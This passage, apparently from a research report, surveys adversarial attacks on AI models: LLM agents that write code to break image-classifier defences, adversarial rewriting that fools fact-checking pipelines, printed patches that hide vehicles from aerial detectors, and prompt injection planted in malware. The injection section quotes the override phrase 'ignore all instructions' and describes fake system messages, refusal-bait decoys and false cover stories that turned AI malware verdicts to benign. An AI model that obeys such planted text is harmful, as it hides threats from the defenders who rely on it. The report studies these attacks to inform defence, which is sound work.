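A³ reduces the computation needed for the search by testing most candidates on only a few images. Suppose it begins by testing 64 candidate attacks on 100 images each. It then tests the best 16 on 200 images and the best 4 on 400, and picks the best one. That takes 6,400 + 3,200 + 1,600 = 11,200 trials, while testing all 64 on 400 images would take 25,600.

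On 10 of 24 defences, A³ produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it was about as strong or slightly stronger. Yao and colleagues left the design of new parts to experts, calling the discovery of truly new attacks a creative process beyond fully automated techniques. A³ also needs the model's full implementation.

Language models made a different approach possible, because they can read a defence's code and write a program to attack it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well they do this on 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 are real research code implementing defences from 46 papers, and the other 24 are known defences rewritten for a Google self-study course to make them easy to analyse.

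The test subjects are agents, meaning language models that run code, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent receives the defence's source code, a working version of the defended model, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, which is 8/255 for colour photographs. It must return altered versions of the images within that budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was on the original images. A model that drops from 90% to 44% counts as broken, even though it still recognizes many of the images.

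General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that follows the four steps a human expert would take. It converts the model into a standard form that takes an image and returns a probability for each label, obtains a usable gradient, tries a one-step attack and extends that attack to many steps. The first paper reported results for two Anthropic language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, which appeared in July 2025, added results for the newer Claude Opus 4 and for an ensemble of agents (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

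| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken (of 24) | Real defences broken (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first paper's two headline figures, 75% on exercises and 21% on real code, come from different models. The paper also reports two conflicting results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code: 6 of 51, given as 13%, and 9 of 51, given as 17%. The conference version uses 13%. Either way, success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises but differed on real code.

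Much of the difficulty lay in general programming rather than in adversarial examples. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted 31 into the required form and obtained a gradient for 22. Its one-step attack worked on 13 and its full attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came at the conversion step. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. In another case, the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the input's pixels, so the program ran without an error but produced a useless gradient.

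The agents also started from code that people had already repaired. The researchers found 211 suitable defence papers with public code, but most of the code still did not run after a few hours of manual work, and they could reproduce only 46 of the papers. Anyone attacking a new defence also has to make these repairs or automate them.

The scores could also be too high because some of the defences already had published attacks, which the language models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. The scores could be too low for current agents. The newest scores are from July 2025, and the rise from 13% to 30% over three Claude models suggests that later models would do better.

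Automated attacks are cheap to attempt, even with a low success rate. They cost between $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. At $0.51 each, attempts on all 51 real defences cost about $26, or $3 to $4 for each defence broken.

Agents have also attacked software that changes in response. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote both attacks and defences for a driving system and a walking robot over eight generations. Each side worked from the opponent's tested code and feedback on how the mission went. The defending agents repaired particular failures but did not achieve lasting robustness. The study covered only these two cases, and neither side had to guess how the other's software worked.

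### Inventing an attack algorithm

An attack algorithm is a general procedure, such as projected gradient descent, that works on many models. In *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched automatically for new algorithms that use only the target's labels. They kept the outline of earlier attacks, in which the attacker starts with a heavily altered image that the model gets wrong, repeatedly proposes a new image closer to the original, and keeps it if the model still gets it wrong. The software only had to invent the rule for proposing the next image.

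The software assembled candidate rules at random from ten basic mathematical operations, such as adding two images or multiplying an image by a number. Because nearly all random rules are useless, it discarded any that ignored part of their input or failed to produce an image closer to the original. It tested the rest on small classifiers that tell two CIFAR-10 categories apart. A single consumer graphics card ran more than 60,000 images a second through these classifiers, so a trial of 10,000 queries took about a sixth of a second. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the price of one commercial image filter, the same trial would cost $24.

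The best rules performed about as well as or better than the leading human-designed attacks of this type, including on larger models and models with defences. However, the algorithm has to query each new model for every image it alters, so it doesn't work against a model whose outputs the adversary cannot obtain.

*L-AutoDA* (2024) used a language model to write the candidate rules and an evolutionary search to improve them. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues reported that AI agents with access to existing attack methods had produced stronger attacks on language models than the best earlier ones.

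This kind of search still depends on people. Fu and colleagues chose the outline, the ten operations and the measure of success, which was how close the altered image came to the original. A search with a different measure would have favoured different rules. For a painted truck, closeness to the original image matters less than whether the paint works from several angles, and someone would have to build that into the score.

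### What the search needs and what an adversary lacks

All of these searches repeat the same loop. The software proposes an attack, tests it, scores the result and uses the score to decide what to try next. To run without people, the loop needs a clear measure of success, trials that take few resources and a stock of known attacks to build on. To attack a particular defence, it usually also needs the defence's code.

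In AutoAdvExBench, a program can measure an attack's success by counting how many of the 1,000 altered images the defended model gets wrong. An adversary of an intelligence service can easily generate many candidate patterns, but it cannot run that count to learn which one works. If it has ten patterns for a single truck, each with an independent 20% chance of hiding it, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An adversary who could test the patterns against the model would find a working one whenever there was one. Without testing, the adversary has to pick one, and the truck's chance of evading the model is still 20%.

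The adversary can score the patterns on surrogates instead, including ones it did not use to make them. That helps it avoid patterns that fool only one model. But the adversary does not know how closely its surrogates resemble the real model, and an automated search makes this problem worse, since the more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well because of a quirk of the surrogates.

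*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports 945 contests across 21 scenarios in which language models attacked language-model agents. The attacking model could read the defender's earlier responses and change its approach. It succeeded in 0–1% of contests in the first round and in 7.9–16.8% over 15 rounds. Some of the increase may come from having more attempts, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Someone who has to move a truck past a satellite only once would not have these repeated attempts.

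Trials are also harder for this adversary to run. Fu and colleagues could test a rule in a fraction of a second because the whole test ran on a computer. An adversary can run digital trials on its own surrogates just as quickly, but a trial with real paint requires repainting a vehicle and photographing it from above. A trial against the service itself requires putting the vehicle where the service might find it.

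Known attacks are the only ingredient the adversary has in full, since AutoAttack, A³ and AutoAdvExBench are all public. But most of these attacks are designed for an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, which the truck's owner cannot do.

The adversary usually lacks the defence's code as well. This seriously hinders A³, which needs the implementation, and agents like those in AutoAdvExBench, which start with a working copy of the model. Agents can still do a lot without such access when the problem is well defined. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark of 70 black-box challenges on attacking AI systems, of which the best models solved up to 61%. On the difficult challenges, they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators. However, an agent gets confirmation when it solves a challenge, and it gets none from an intelligence service's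 model.

The service can use automated attacks to find its model's weaknesses before an adversary does, because it owns the code, knows the right answers for its test images and can run thousands of trials on its own computers. An adversary would be in the same position if it stole the model or if the service used a public model without changing it. It could then run every search described here offline and would have to expose a vehicle only once, after finding a pattern that fooled an exact copy of the model.

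## Evading models that analyse text

The writer of a message can choose every word, whereas the owner of a truck can change little more than its paint. The model also receives exactly the characters the writer typed, unaffected by weather or camera angle. But the recipient still has to understand the message, which limits how far the writer can alter it.

### Why text needs a different search

Attacks on images rely on changes too small for a person to notice. Text has no equivalent, because it consists of separate words and characters. For example, no word lies 3% of the way from "dawn" to "dusk". A gradient can still show which way to shift the numbers that represent a word inside the model, but there is usually no word at the resulting point, so the software has to try real words instead.

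The usual perturbation budget does not work for text either. Suppose an intercepted message reads "The convoy leaves the depot at dawn." Replacing "leaves" with "departs" keeps the meaning, but replacing "dawn" with "dusk", also a one-word change, would make anyone who acts on the message arrive about twelve hours late. Researchers therefore limit the change in meaning rather than the number of changed words. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, give the usual rule that the altered text must keep its meaning and grammar and must not make a human reader suspicious.

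Success rates for attacks on text depend on how strictly the researchers checked that the altered text kept its meaning. A program can only estimate whether two sentences mean the same thing, whereas it can measure exactly how much a pixel in an image has changed.

### Replacing words and rewriting sentences

The older methods work on single words. The software identifies the words that most affect the model's score and replaces them with synonyms, misspellings or words that a language model suggests for the gap. A sentence of 20 words with ten possible substitutes for each has more than 10²⁰ versions, so the software needs the model's scores to decide which word to change next. The trained attacker in *RL-ATTACK* is also one of these word-level methods.

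The newer methods use a language model to rewrite the whole sentence, changing its vocabulary, order and structure together. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, compared the two approaches on language models used to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. They used language models to explain the target's classification, turn the explanation into instructions, rewrite the text, and check that the new text resembles the old one, repeating the process for up to eight rounds.

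Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, this method succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the data set, at an average cost of $0.07 per text. An earlier method, which used typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases, never succeeded on more than 1.2%. Of the rewrites that fooled one model, 68% to 100% also fooled another that was not used in the attack.

Some of this success comes from rewrites that lost the original meaning. When Sultana and colleagues read the rewrites, they found that hateful and toxic comments had often become milder, spam messages had lost their links and phone numbers, and some fake news had turned into openly fictional scenes. A classifier is right to pass a comment that is no longer hateful. This could also explain part of the transfer, since every good classifier should pass such a comment.

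### Two agents and ten queries

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked four automated fact-checking pipelines, which resemble an analyst's tools more closely than a single classifier does. Such a pipeline takes a claim, searches for evidence and compares the two. Verifact and ICL are research systems that combine Google searches with a language model, Perplexity is a commercial service with live web search, and ClaimBuster is an older system that matches words.

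The attacker sees only the pipeline's verdict, true or false, and may ask for it ten times per claim. The attacker also knows whether the claim is really true, which is reasonable for someone spreading a falsehood on purpose. Each round has four steps:

1. The first agent, a language model, rewrites the claim.
2. Software checks the rewrite. Two programs measure its similarity to the original, one language model confirms that the central assertion has survived, and another confirms that the text reads naturally.
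3. The pipeline judges the rewrite. If the verdict is wrong and the rewrite has passed every check, the attack has succeeded.
4. Otherwise a second agent reads the earlier attempts and their results, and writes new instructions for the first.

Both agents ran on GPT-4o. The researchers drew 500 claims from a collection of political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated.

| Pipeline | Accuracy on the original claims | Best word-level method | First agent alone | Both agents | Both agents, text simplified first |
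|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 10.4% |

The last four columns give attack success rates. ClaimBuster failed on 97% of the rewritten claims because its word matching often found no evidence for a claim in new wording.

The published rates appear to be percentages of the claims that a pipeline had first judged correctly, such as 86 of 431 for Perplexity, rather than of all 500. They also come from a single run, and the researchers estimate that sampling error alone could move them by about four percentage points either way.

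The comparison with word-level methods gives the agents an advantage because they queried the pipelines directly. The word-level methods need scores, which the pipelines do not return, so the researchers ran them against a surrogate classifier and passed the results on to the pipelines. The first agent alone is a fairer test of rewriting because it had the same access as the word-level methods, and it still did much better than any of them.

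The second agent added 10.2 points against ICL, 5.4 against Perplexity and 4.4 against Verifact. Bethany and colleagues conclude that revising the instructions helps most against the most robust targets. Their results only partly support this, because Perplexity was the hardest to fool, yet the gain against it was about half that against ICL.

The attack costs $0.30 to $0.50 per claim and takes 45 to 90 seconds. Dividing the cost by the success rates gives roughly $0.75 to $2.50 for each claim that gets past a modern pipeline. Stopping after five rounds would halve the cost and keep most of the successes, because the agents reached 60% to 75% of their final success rate by the fourth round.

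The test probably overstates how easy it would be to fool a good pipeline, because the pipelines it used were making many mistakes before anyone attacked them. About 85% of the statements in the full collection are false, so a program that always answered "false" would be right on about 85% of a sample with the same mix, which is better than ICL or Verifact managed.

The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, rose from about an eighth-grade reading level to college level, and used more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". A claim that something "might" have happened is weaker than a claim that it did, and may be true where the original was false. The researchers set their similarity thresholds using three human judges and 200 pairs of sentences, but people did not review the successful attacks.

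This pattern led the researchers to a defence in which GPT-4o restated each claim in simple, direct language before the pipeline processed it. This cut the attacks' success rate by 48% to 65% on the modern pipelines and by 40% on ClaimBuster, where 58% of the attacks still worked. These cuts are relative, so Verifact still misjudged about one rewritten claim in five.

Bethany and colleagues simplified rewrites that the agents had produced against undefended pipelines, and do not report running the attack again with the simplifier in place. An adaptive attacker would let the agents search against the simplifier and the pipeline together, and the second agent could then learn from the verdicts which rewrites survive simplification. The lower success rates measured with simplification are therefore best taken as a minimum for such an attacker. Sultana and colleagues tested a similar defence,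 paraphrasing, on another set of PolitiFact statements, and it undid at most 10% of their successful rewrites. Their classifiers judged statements without searching for evidence, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason for caution about simplification.

The attack also depends on the verdicts when it uses only the first agent, which had up to ten tries and stopped at the first rewrite that worked. The published success rates are therefore too high for an attacker who never sees an intelligence service's verdicts. The researchers did not test whether a rewrite that fools one pipeline also fools another.

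### People against a language model

Pfründer and colleagues had people and a language model try to fool the same classifier, which predicts from the wording of a personal story whether the writer lived through it or made it up. An intelligence service might want such a tool to screen informants' accounts.

The study measures the classifier by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true story gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means that every true story ranks above every false one, and guessing would give 0.5. The AUC does not depend on any threshold.

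Each attacker had to get the classifier to label a true story false, or a false one true, without changing the story's meaning or changing its length by more than 20 words. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each. The language model was Meta's Llama 3.3, which had done better than two other open models in a preliminary test. After the researchers removed invalid attempts, including the 70 human rewrites that differed most from the original story, 223 human and 278 model attacks remained.

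| Attacker | False stories that now passed as true | True stories that now passed as false | AUC after the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 0.59 | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 0.77 | 46% |

The AUC was 0.86 before the attacks, so people appear to have lowered it far more than the model did. The model was much better at hiding lies, though, because it made nearly all stories sound more truthful, even when it was supposed to make them sound less truthful.

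The AUC does not reflect this because it depends only on how the stories are ranked. Suppose that every true story scores 0.9 and every false one 0.1, and that rewriting raises these scores to 0.95 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now accepts every false story, but the AUC remains 1 because the true stories still rank higher. An operator who knew about the shift could raise the threshold to 0.8 and catch every false story again, but one who did not would see only that the classifier was accepting more stories as true.

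The fall from 0.86 also understates the effect of both attacks. The classifier's AUC was 0.86 on its full test set of 505 stories, but the attackers used only stories that it had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. This selection guaranteed that every true story scored above every false one, so the AUC before the attack was 1.

The researchers then asked Llama 3.3 to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning lies or classifiers. A single paraphrase made 35.4% of the false stories pass as true, compared with 53.8% for the first attempt of the deliberate attack. Pfründer and colleagues warn that retelling, translating or summarising a story might have the same effect. An intelligence service that transcribes and translates what it collects could therefore inadvertently remove the signs of lying before the classifier reads the text.

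People needed more attempts than the model, 4.5 on average against 3.0, and took a median of 26 minutes over the task, which cost about £3.90 per story at the study's rate of £9 an hour. Unlike the model, they succeeded in making truths sound like lies, which is what someone trying to discredit a genuine informant would want. The study tested only one classifier and one model with a single style of prompt, so a stronger model with better instructions might also be able to do this.

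### Prompt injection

Prompt injection adds text meant to change what the model does with the evidence, whereas rewriting changes how the evidence is worded. In the direct form, which *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) dates to September 2022, the user of a language model types the added text. An adversary of an intelligence service would use the indirect form, which followed in 2023, and plant the text in a web page, email or file that the service collects.

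Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the analyst's question and the source material as one stream of text. If a captured document contains a sentence worded like an instruction, the model may follow it. The attacker does not need gradients, scores or a surrogate model, but does have to guess what the analyst will ask. For example, an order to answer "not spam" is of little use against a model asked for a summary.

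Models differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to injection attacks. Sultana and colleagues tested a standard injection attack alongside their rewriting method. The injection attack succeeded on 38% to 100% of texts against Llama 3, which does not strictly separate the operator's instructions from the user's text. It succeeded on 0% to 5.8% against GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained to give the operator's instructions priority. When they asked a second language model to look for tampering, it detected all the successful injections but missed more than nine in ten of the rewritten texts.

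### Malicious software addressed to AI analysts

The best-documented cases come from the analysis of malicious software. Security companies extract the readable text from a suspicious file and ask a language model what the file does, and some malware writers now include text meant for that model. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the practice to a simple remote-control script from January 2025. The script contained a comment, which had no effect on how the program ran, assuring AI models that the script was harmless. Over the next 15 months, the security group Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four different authors. Attackers can reuse such a comment by copying it, without any automated search.

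In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described a malware prototype that contained text instructing any AI model reading it to ignore its previous instructions. The attempt failed against some models. By 2026, groups that researchers link to governments were also using the technique. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes Mac malware that its analysts attribute with high confidence to a North Korea-aligned cluster of activity. The malware carried 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI tool abandon or refuse the analysis. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*, the messages imitated the tool's internal warnings, including those for expired credentials and memory errors.

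*GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a script from the war in Ukraine in which the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had placed a decoy comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. The group apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the malicious code. UAC-0099 has also passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026). ESET calls the comment "a very simple attempt", and it shows only that the group expected its target's defences to include an AI model.

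The effect of a refusal depends on how the operator has set up the pipeline. If the system treats an unfinished analysis as "nothing found", the refusal has the same effect as a missed detection. If the system sends every unfinished file to a person, the decoy brings the malware to an analyst's attention sooner.

Other attackers add large amounts of text. ESET describes a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times ahead of its malicious code, apparently to fill the limit on how much text a model can read at once. Phishing emails have included a newsletter or an entire romance novel in type too small for people to see, to make the message look harmless to a filter. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports that the company that found these emails had not seen the technique succeed.

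### How often the planted text works

Fetterman counted 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, that carried text aimed at AI analysers. In tests, the best techniques swayed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That is a rate per run, so a model that clears a file once may flag it the next time. The planted text must be readable to have any effect, so a defender can search for it.

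Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) tested how the number of notices addressed to AI reviewers affects the detection of malicious scripts. The internet company had found a script on its servers with thousands of lines of such notices in several languages. It inserted similar notices into 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, and had seven language models assess them in 18,400 calls. With up to 20 notices, the most vulnerable model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 notices, most models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud, and one flagged 91% of the scripts.

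Detection was lowest, at 53% across all models, when the notices made up less than 1% of a file. Cloudflare reads this as a sign that subtle persuasion works best. But file size could explain much of the low rate, because a few notices make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is fairly long, and the models did badly on long files anyway. They caught only 12% to 18% of malicious files above 3 megabytes, with or without notices, because the malicious lines were buried in ordinary library code.

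The most effective planted text in these studies was a false cover story rather than an instruction. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to malicious programs that presented each as a legitimate security product whose suspicious behaviour was part of its function. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 35 of 50 programs malicious without the cover story, but called 30 of those 35 benign once it was added. Direct instructions planted in the same files changed none of the 35 verdicts.

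Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, mostly kept the verdict but rated the programs as less severe and were less confident. That can still help the attacker where analysts review files in order of severity, because they reach the file later.

A cover story also suits an adversary who gets no feedback. Choi and colleagues wrote the text before the test and allowed one query per program, so the attack did not depend on trying variants until one passed. The model has to judge whether a claim in the evidence is true, and it usually cannot check this from the file alone. A spy's forged papers work on human readers for the same reason. When the researchers told Gemini to verify claims in the evidence before relying on them, it still accepted the cover story for 15 of the 35 programs.

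## Evading imagery, radar and speech models in the field

Unlike a typed message, a pattern on a truck reaches the model only after light, air, a lens and a sensor have changed it, and the truck's owner controls none of these. Most published image attacks skip this stage because the researchers add the computed change directly to the image file.

An adversary could alter the image files only by breaking into the computers that carry them. Zhang and colleagues set that case aside in their RAND study, since an intruder with such access could do greater damage in other ways. In a technical paper from the same team, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) mention one exception, in which one organisation collects the images and another analyses them, so an intruder could alter the files on the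 way. Otherwise, the adversary has to change the vehicle, the radar echo or the voice itself.

### What the sensor receives

Images taken from farther away lose fine detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, consider a decal two metres wide with a pattern of 256 by 256 cells. If each pixel of the aerial image covers 5.6 centimetres, the decal fills about 36 by 36 pixels. Each pixel then averages about 50 cells, which removes any effect that depends on differences between neighbouring cells. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the resolution of one public collection of satellite images, the decal would fill only about 7 by 7 pixels.

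A camera directly above a roof records its full length, but from 70 degrees off the vertical the roof appears about a third as long. Sunlight and surroundings also change how its colours appear. During RAND's test in the Californian desert, sunlight glared off the vehicle, its wheels threw up dust, and trees hid part of it.

Printing also changes a pattern before any camera records it. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scan with the original colours. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid. An attack computed with the full range of screen colours therefore relies partly on colours that the printer cannot produce.

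### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers a limited part of a scene and makes a model err. The attacker may use any printable colour inside the patch but changes nothing outside it, so the perturbation budget limits the patch's area, not how much each pixel may change. A patch is usually obvious to a person, unlike the faint changes in earlier examples, but a person may never see the image if the model discards it first.

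To make a patch that works from many views, attackers use a method called expectation over transformation. It looks for the pattern P that gives the lowest average score:

P* = argmin_P E[ s(x ⊕ T(P)) ]

Here x is a photograph, T is a random change of size, angle or lighting, ⊕ means pasting the changed pattern into the photograph, and s is the detector's score. E is the average over many photographs and many random changes.

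The software starts with random colours and follows the gradient in small steps, as in projected gradient descent, but uses a different photograph and random change at each step. Over thousands of steps, adjustments that help in only one view tend to cancel out, while those that help in most views add up.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, added two penalties for patterns that would print badly. For each photograph they minimised

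L(P) = s_max + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

where s_max is the highest score that the detector gives to any box in the image. The non-printability score, NPS, adds up how far each cell's colour lies from the nearest colour that a printer can make. The total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring cells, so it favours smooth patterns.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the weight given to smoothness when optimising patches for digital tests. Patches optimised without the smoothness term lowered the detector's scores by 33% on average. Weights of 1 to 2.5 lowered them by about 80%, but a weight of 40 produced patches of nearly uniform colour that lowered them by only 47%. Both teams also simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in brightness during optimisation, which made their patches less effective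 at lowering scores.

The method prepares a patch only for the changes the attacker includes. If the software tries sizes between half and twice the original, the patch may fail at a tenth of the original size.

### RAND's Jeep test

RAND's researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in Kern County, California, while a hired drone filmed it. They collected 22 videos, some with patches and some without, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). They fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The main patches were on paper four feet (1.2 metres) square.

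The detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used network that draws boxes around objects in an image. The researchers trained three of them further on overhead images and gave the attacker full knowledge of each. They pasted the patches digitally into each model's test images.

They measured the effect with mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for detectors. A box counts as correct if it names the right category and overlaps the real object closely enough. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that receive a correct box. As the operator lowers the confidence threshold, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of this figure across categories. RAND's figures for the patches also average over several overlap requirements,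 from 50% to 95%.

Suppose the test images contain one truck. If the correct box has the highest score, average precision is 100%. If nine false boxes score higher, only one of the top ten boxes is correct, so average precision is 10%. Recall is still 100% because the model still detects the truck.

The results below are for the larger of RAND's two digital patches. The recall figures include up to 100 boxes per image, regardless of their scores.

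| Images used for further training | mAP, no patch | mAP, random pattern | mAP, optimised patch | Recall, no patch | Recall, optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars photographed from aircraft | 45% | 27% | 0% | 62% | 1% |
| A Humvee filmed from a drone | 71% | 71% | 2% | 77% | 73% |
| Satellite images with 60 categories | 5% | 3% | 2% | 12% | 3% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as a fall in detection to nearly zero, which is accurate for the model trained on cars. The satellite model's score could not fall far, since it was only 5% before the attack, compared with about 22% for the baseline model released with the same data set. The Humvee model still drew a correct box around most Humvees, but it gave false boxes higher scores. An operator would receive many false alarms, and would miss the Humvee only if its box scored below the threshold.

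The printed patches did much worse. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which one worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues, in the RAND report published six months later, report that the patches had some effect at low altitude but none above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer distinguish the pattern. In their example from 100 feet, the patches made the models recognise the Jeep as two objects instead of one, an error that does not hide it.

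The patches most likely failed because of their scale. When the researchers photographed them up close with a phone, they produced false detections. The digital patches also worked on frames from the desert, so the scenery was not the problem. But when the researchers shrank a digital patch to 89.5% of its size, it no longer had any effect.

The printed patches were much smaller than the scale they were computed for. One patch was 160 pixels wide and was computed from satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, so it corresponded to a pattern 48 metres across. The paper version was about a fortieth of that width and would have filled four by four pixels in a satellite image of the same resolution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an effective patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which could protect only targets that seldom move.

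That estimate applies to patches computed for satellite-sized pixels, and a smaller pattern might still work if it were computed for the camera that will film it. The researchers randomly resized only one of the patches during training, and only to between half and twice its original size. The patches were also better at creating false boxes than at hiding the object beneath them. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that it would make no sense for someone trying to hide the Jeep to attach such a patch to it, and say they did so to film the patch against many backgrounds.

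### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues had tested patches under conditions more favourable to the attacker. They photographed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They computed a separate patch for each place from hundreds of images of that place, with full knowledge of the detector, a network called YOLOv3. Then they printed the patches, placed them on or around three cars and filmed the same places again.

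The patches on the roofs were 1.2 by 0.8 metres, slightly smaller than RAND's main print, but they still lowered the detector's average score for a car by 25% to 80% in the published measurements, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. (The paper's text gives the upper figure as 85%.) If the threshold is 0.5, the detector misses a car that starts at 0.9 once its score falls by about 45%. The average fall was larger than that in nine of the eleven settings.

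Both heights are above the 100 feet at which RAND's patches stopped working, so 100 feet is not a general limit. Altitude itself matters less than how many pixels the patch fills and whether the attacker prepared for that number.

The attacker in this test knew the place, the camera's height and the detector, none of which a driver hiding from a satellite or an unfamiliar drone would know for certain. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering part of the car. In the digital version of the car-park test, a random pattern on the roof lowered scores by 51%, compared with 88% for an optimised one. Some of the fall measured in the real videos was therefore probably unrelated to the optimisation, but the researchers did not report filming any cars with random patterns.

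Patterns around the car did worse in the field than in digital tests. In the digital tests for the side street, strips on the ground lowered scores more than a roof patch did, but in videos of the same street the roof patch worked better. Woo and Lee suggest this is because a ground strip has to line up with the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about patterns that leave the target uncovered, and report strong results that carried over between several aerial detectors.

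### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that a patch would fail to hide a moving vehicle even if it worked on 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider enough for a good algorithm to track it.

According to a note, the estimate assumes that errors are uncorrelated between frames. But consecutive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, so the angle, distance and light barely change, and a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

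Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles for ten seconds each, or 30,000 frames in total. In each case below, the patch fails in 300 frames on average, but the failures are spread differently.

| How the frames are related | Vehicles detected at least once |
|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | about 95 of 100 |
| All frames within the same second give the same result | about 10 of 100 |
| All frames of the same vehicle give the same result | 1 of 100 |

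The first row follows from 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, which is 95%. In the second, each vehicle has ten independent chances of being detected, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ is 10%. The average wait for a detection is then 100 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds in the first row. In the last row, 99 drivers are never detected and one is detected throughout.

The available field results suggest that errors cluster. Du and colleagues plotted the scores frame by frame and found lasting differences between cars. In the car park, a white car in the sun kept 75% of its usual score, while a blue car in the shade kept 21%. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a ground-level test with a detector in a slowly approaching car. Once the car was within four metres of a pedestrian wearing a printed patch, the detector missed the pedestrian for more than two seconds without a break, which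 is over 60 consecutive frames at 30 frames a second. RAND's finding that altitude matters also suggests clustering, because a drone's altitude changes little from one frame to the next.

Clustered detections can also help the searching side. To limit false alarms, an operator may require detections in three consecutive frames before sending an alert. If each frame independently had a 1% chance of detection, three in a row would occur only about once in nine hours of video. When detections cluster, a single failure of the patch is more likely to last long enough to trigger the alert.

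The estimate applies only to video. A satellite may take a single photograph per pass, and a patch that worked on 99% of photographs would fail to hide the vehicle about once in a hundred passes.

### Radar reflectors

Synthetic aperture radar makes images from radio pulses. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it moves and combines their echoes to simulate a much longer antenna. The radar works at night and can penetrate vegetation. The colour of a vehicle's paint doesn't affect the image, so an adversary trying to evade a model has to change the echo.

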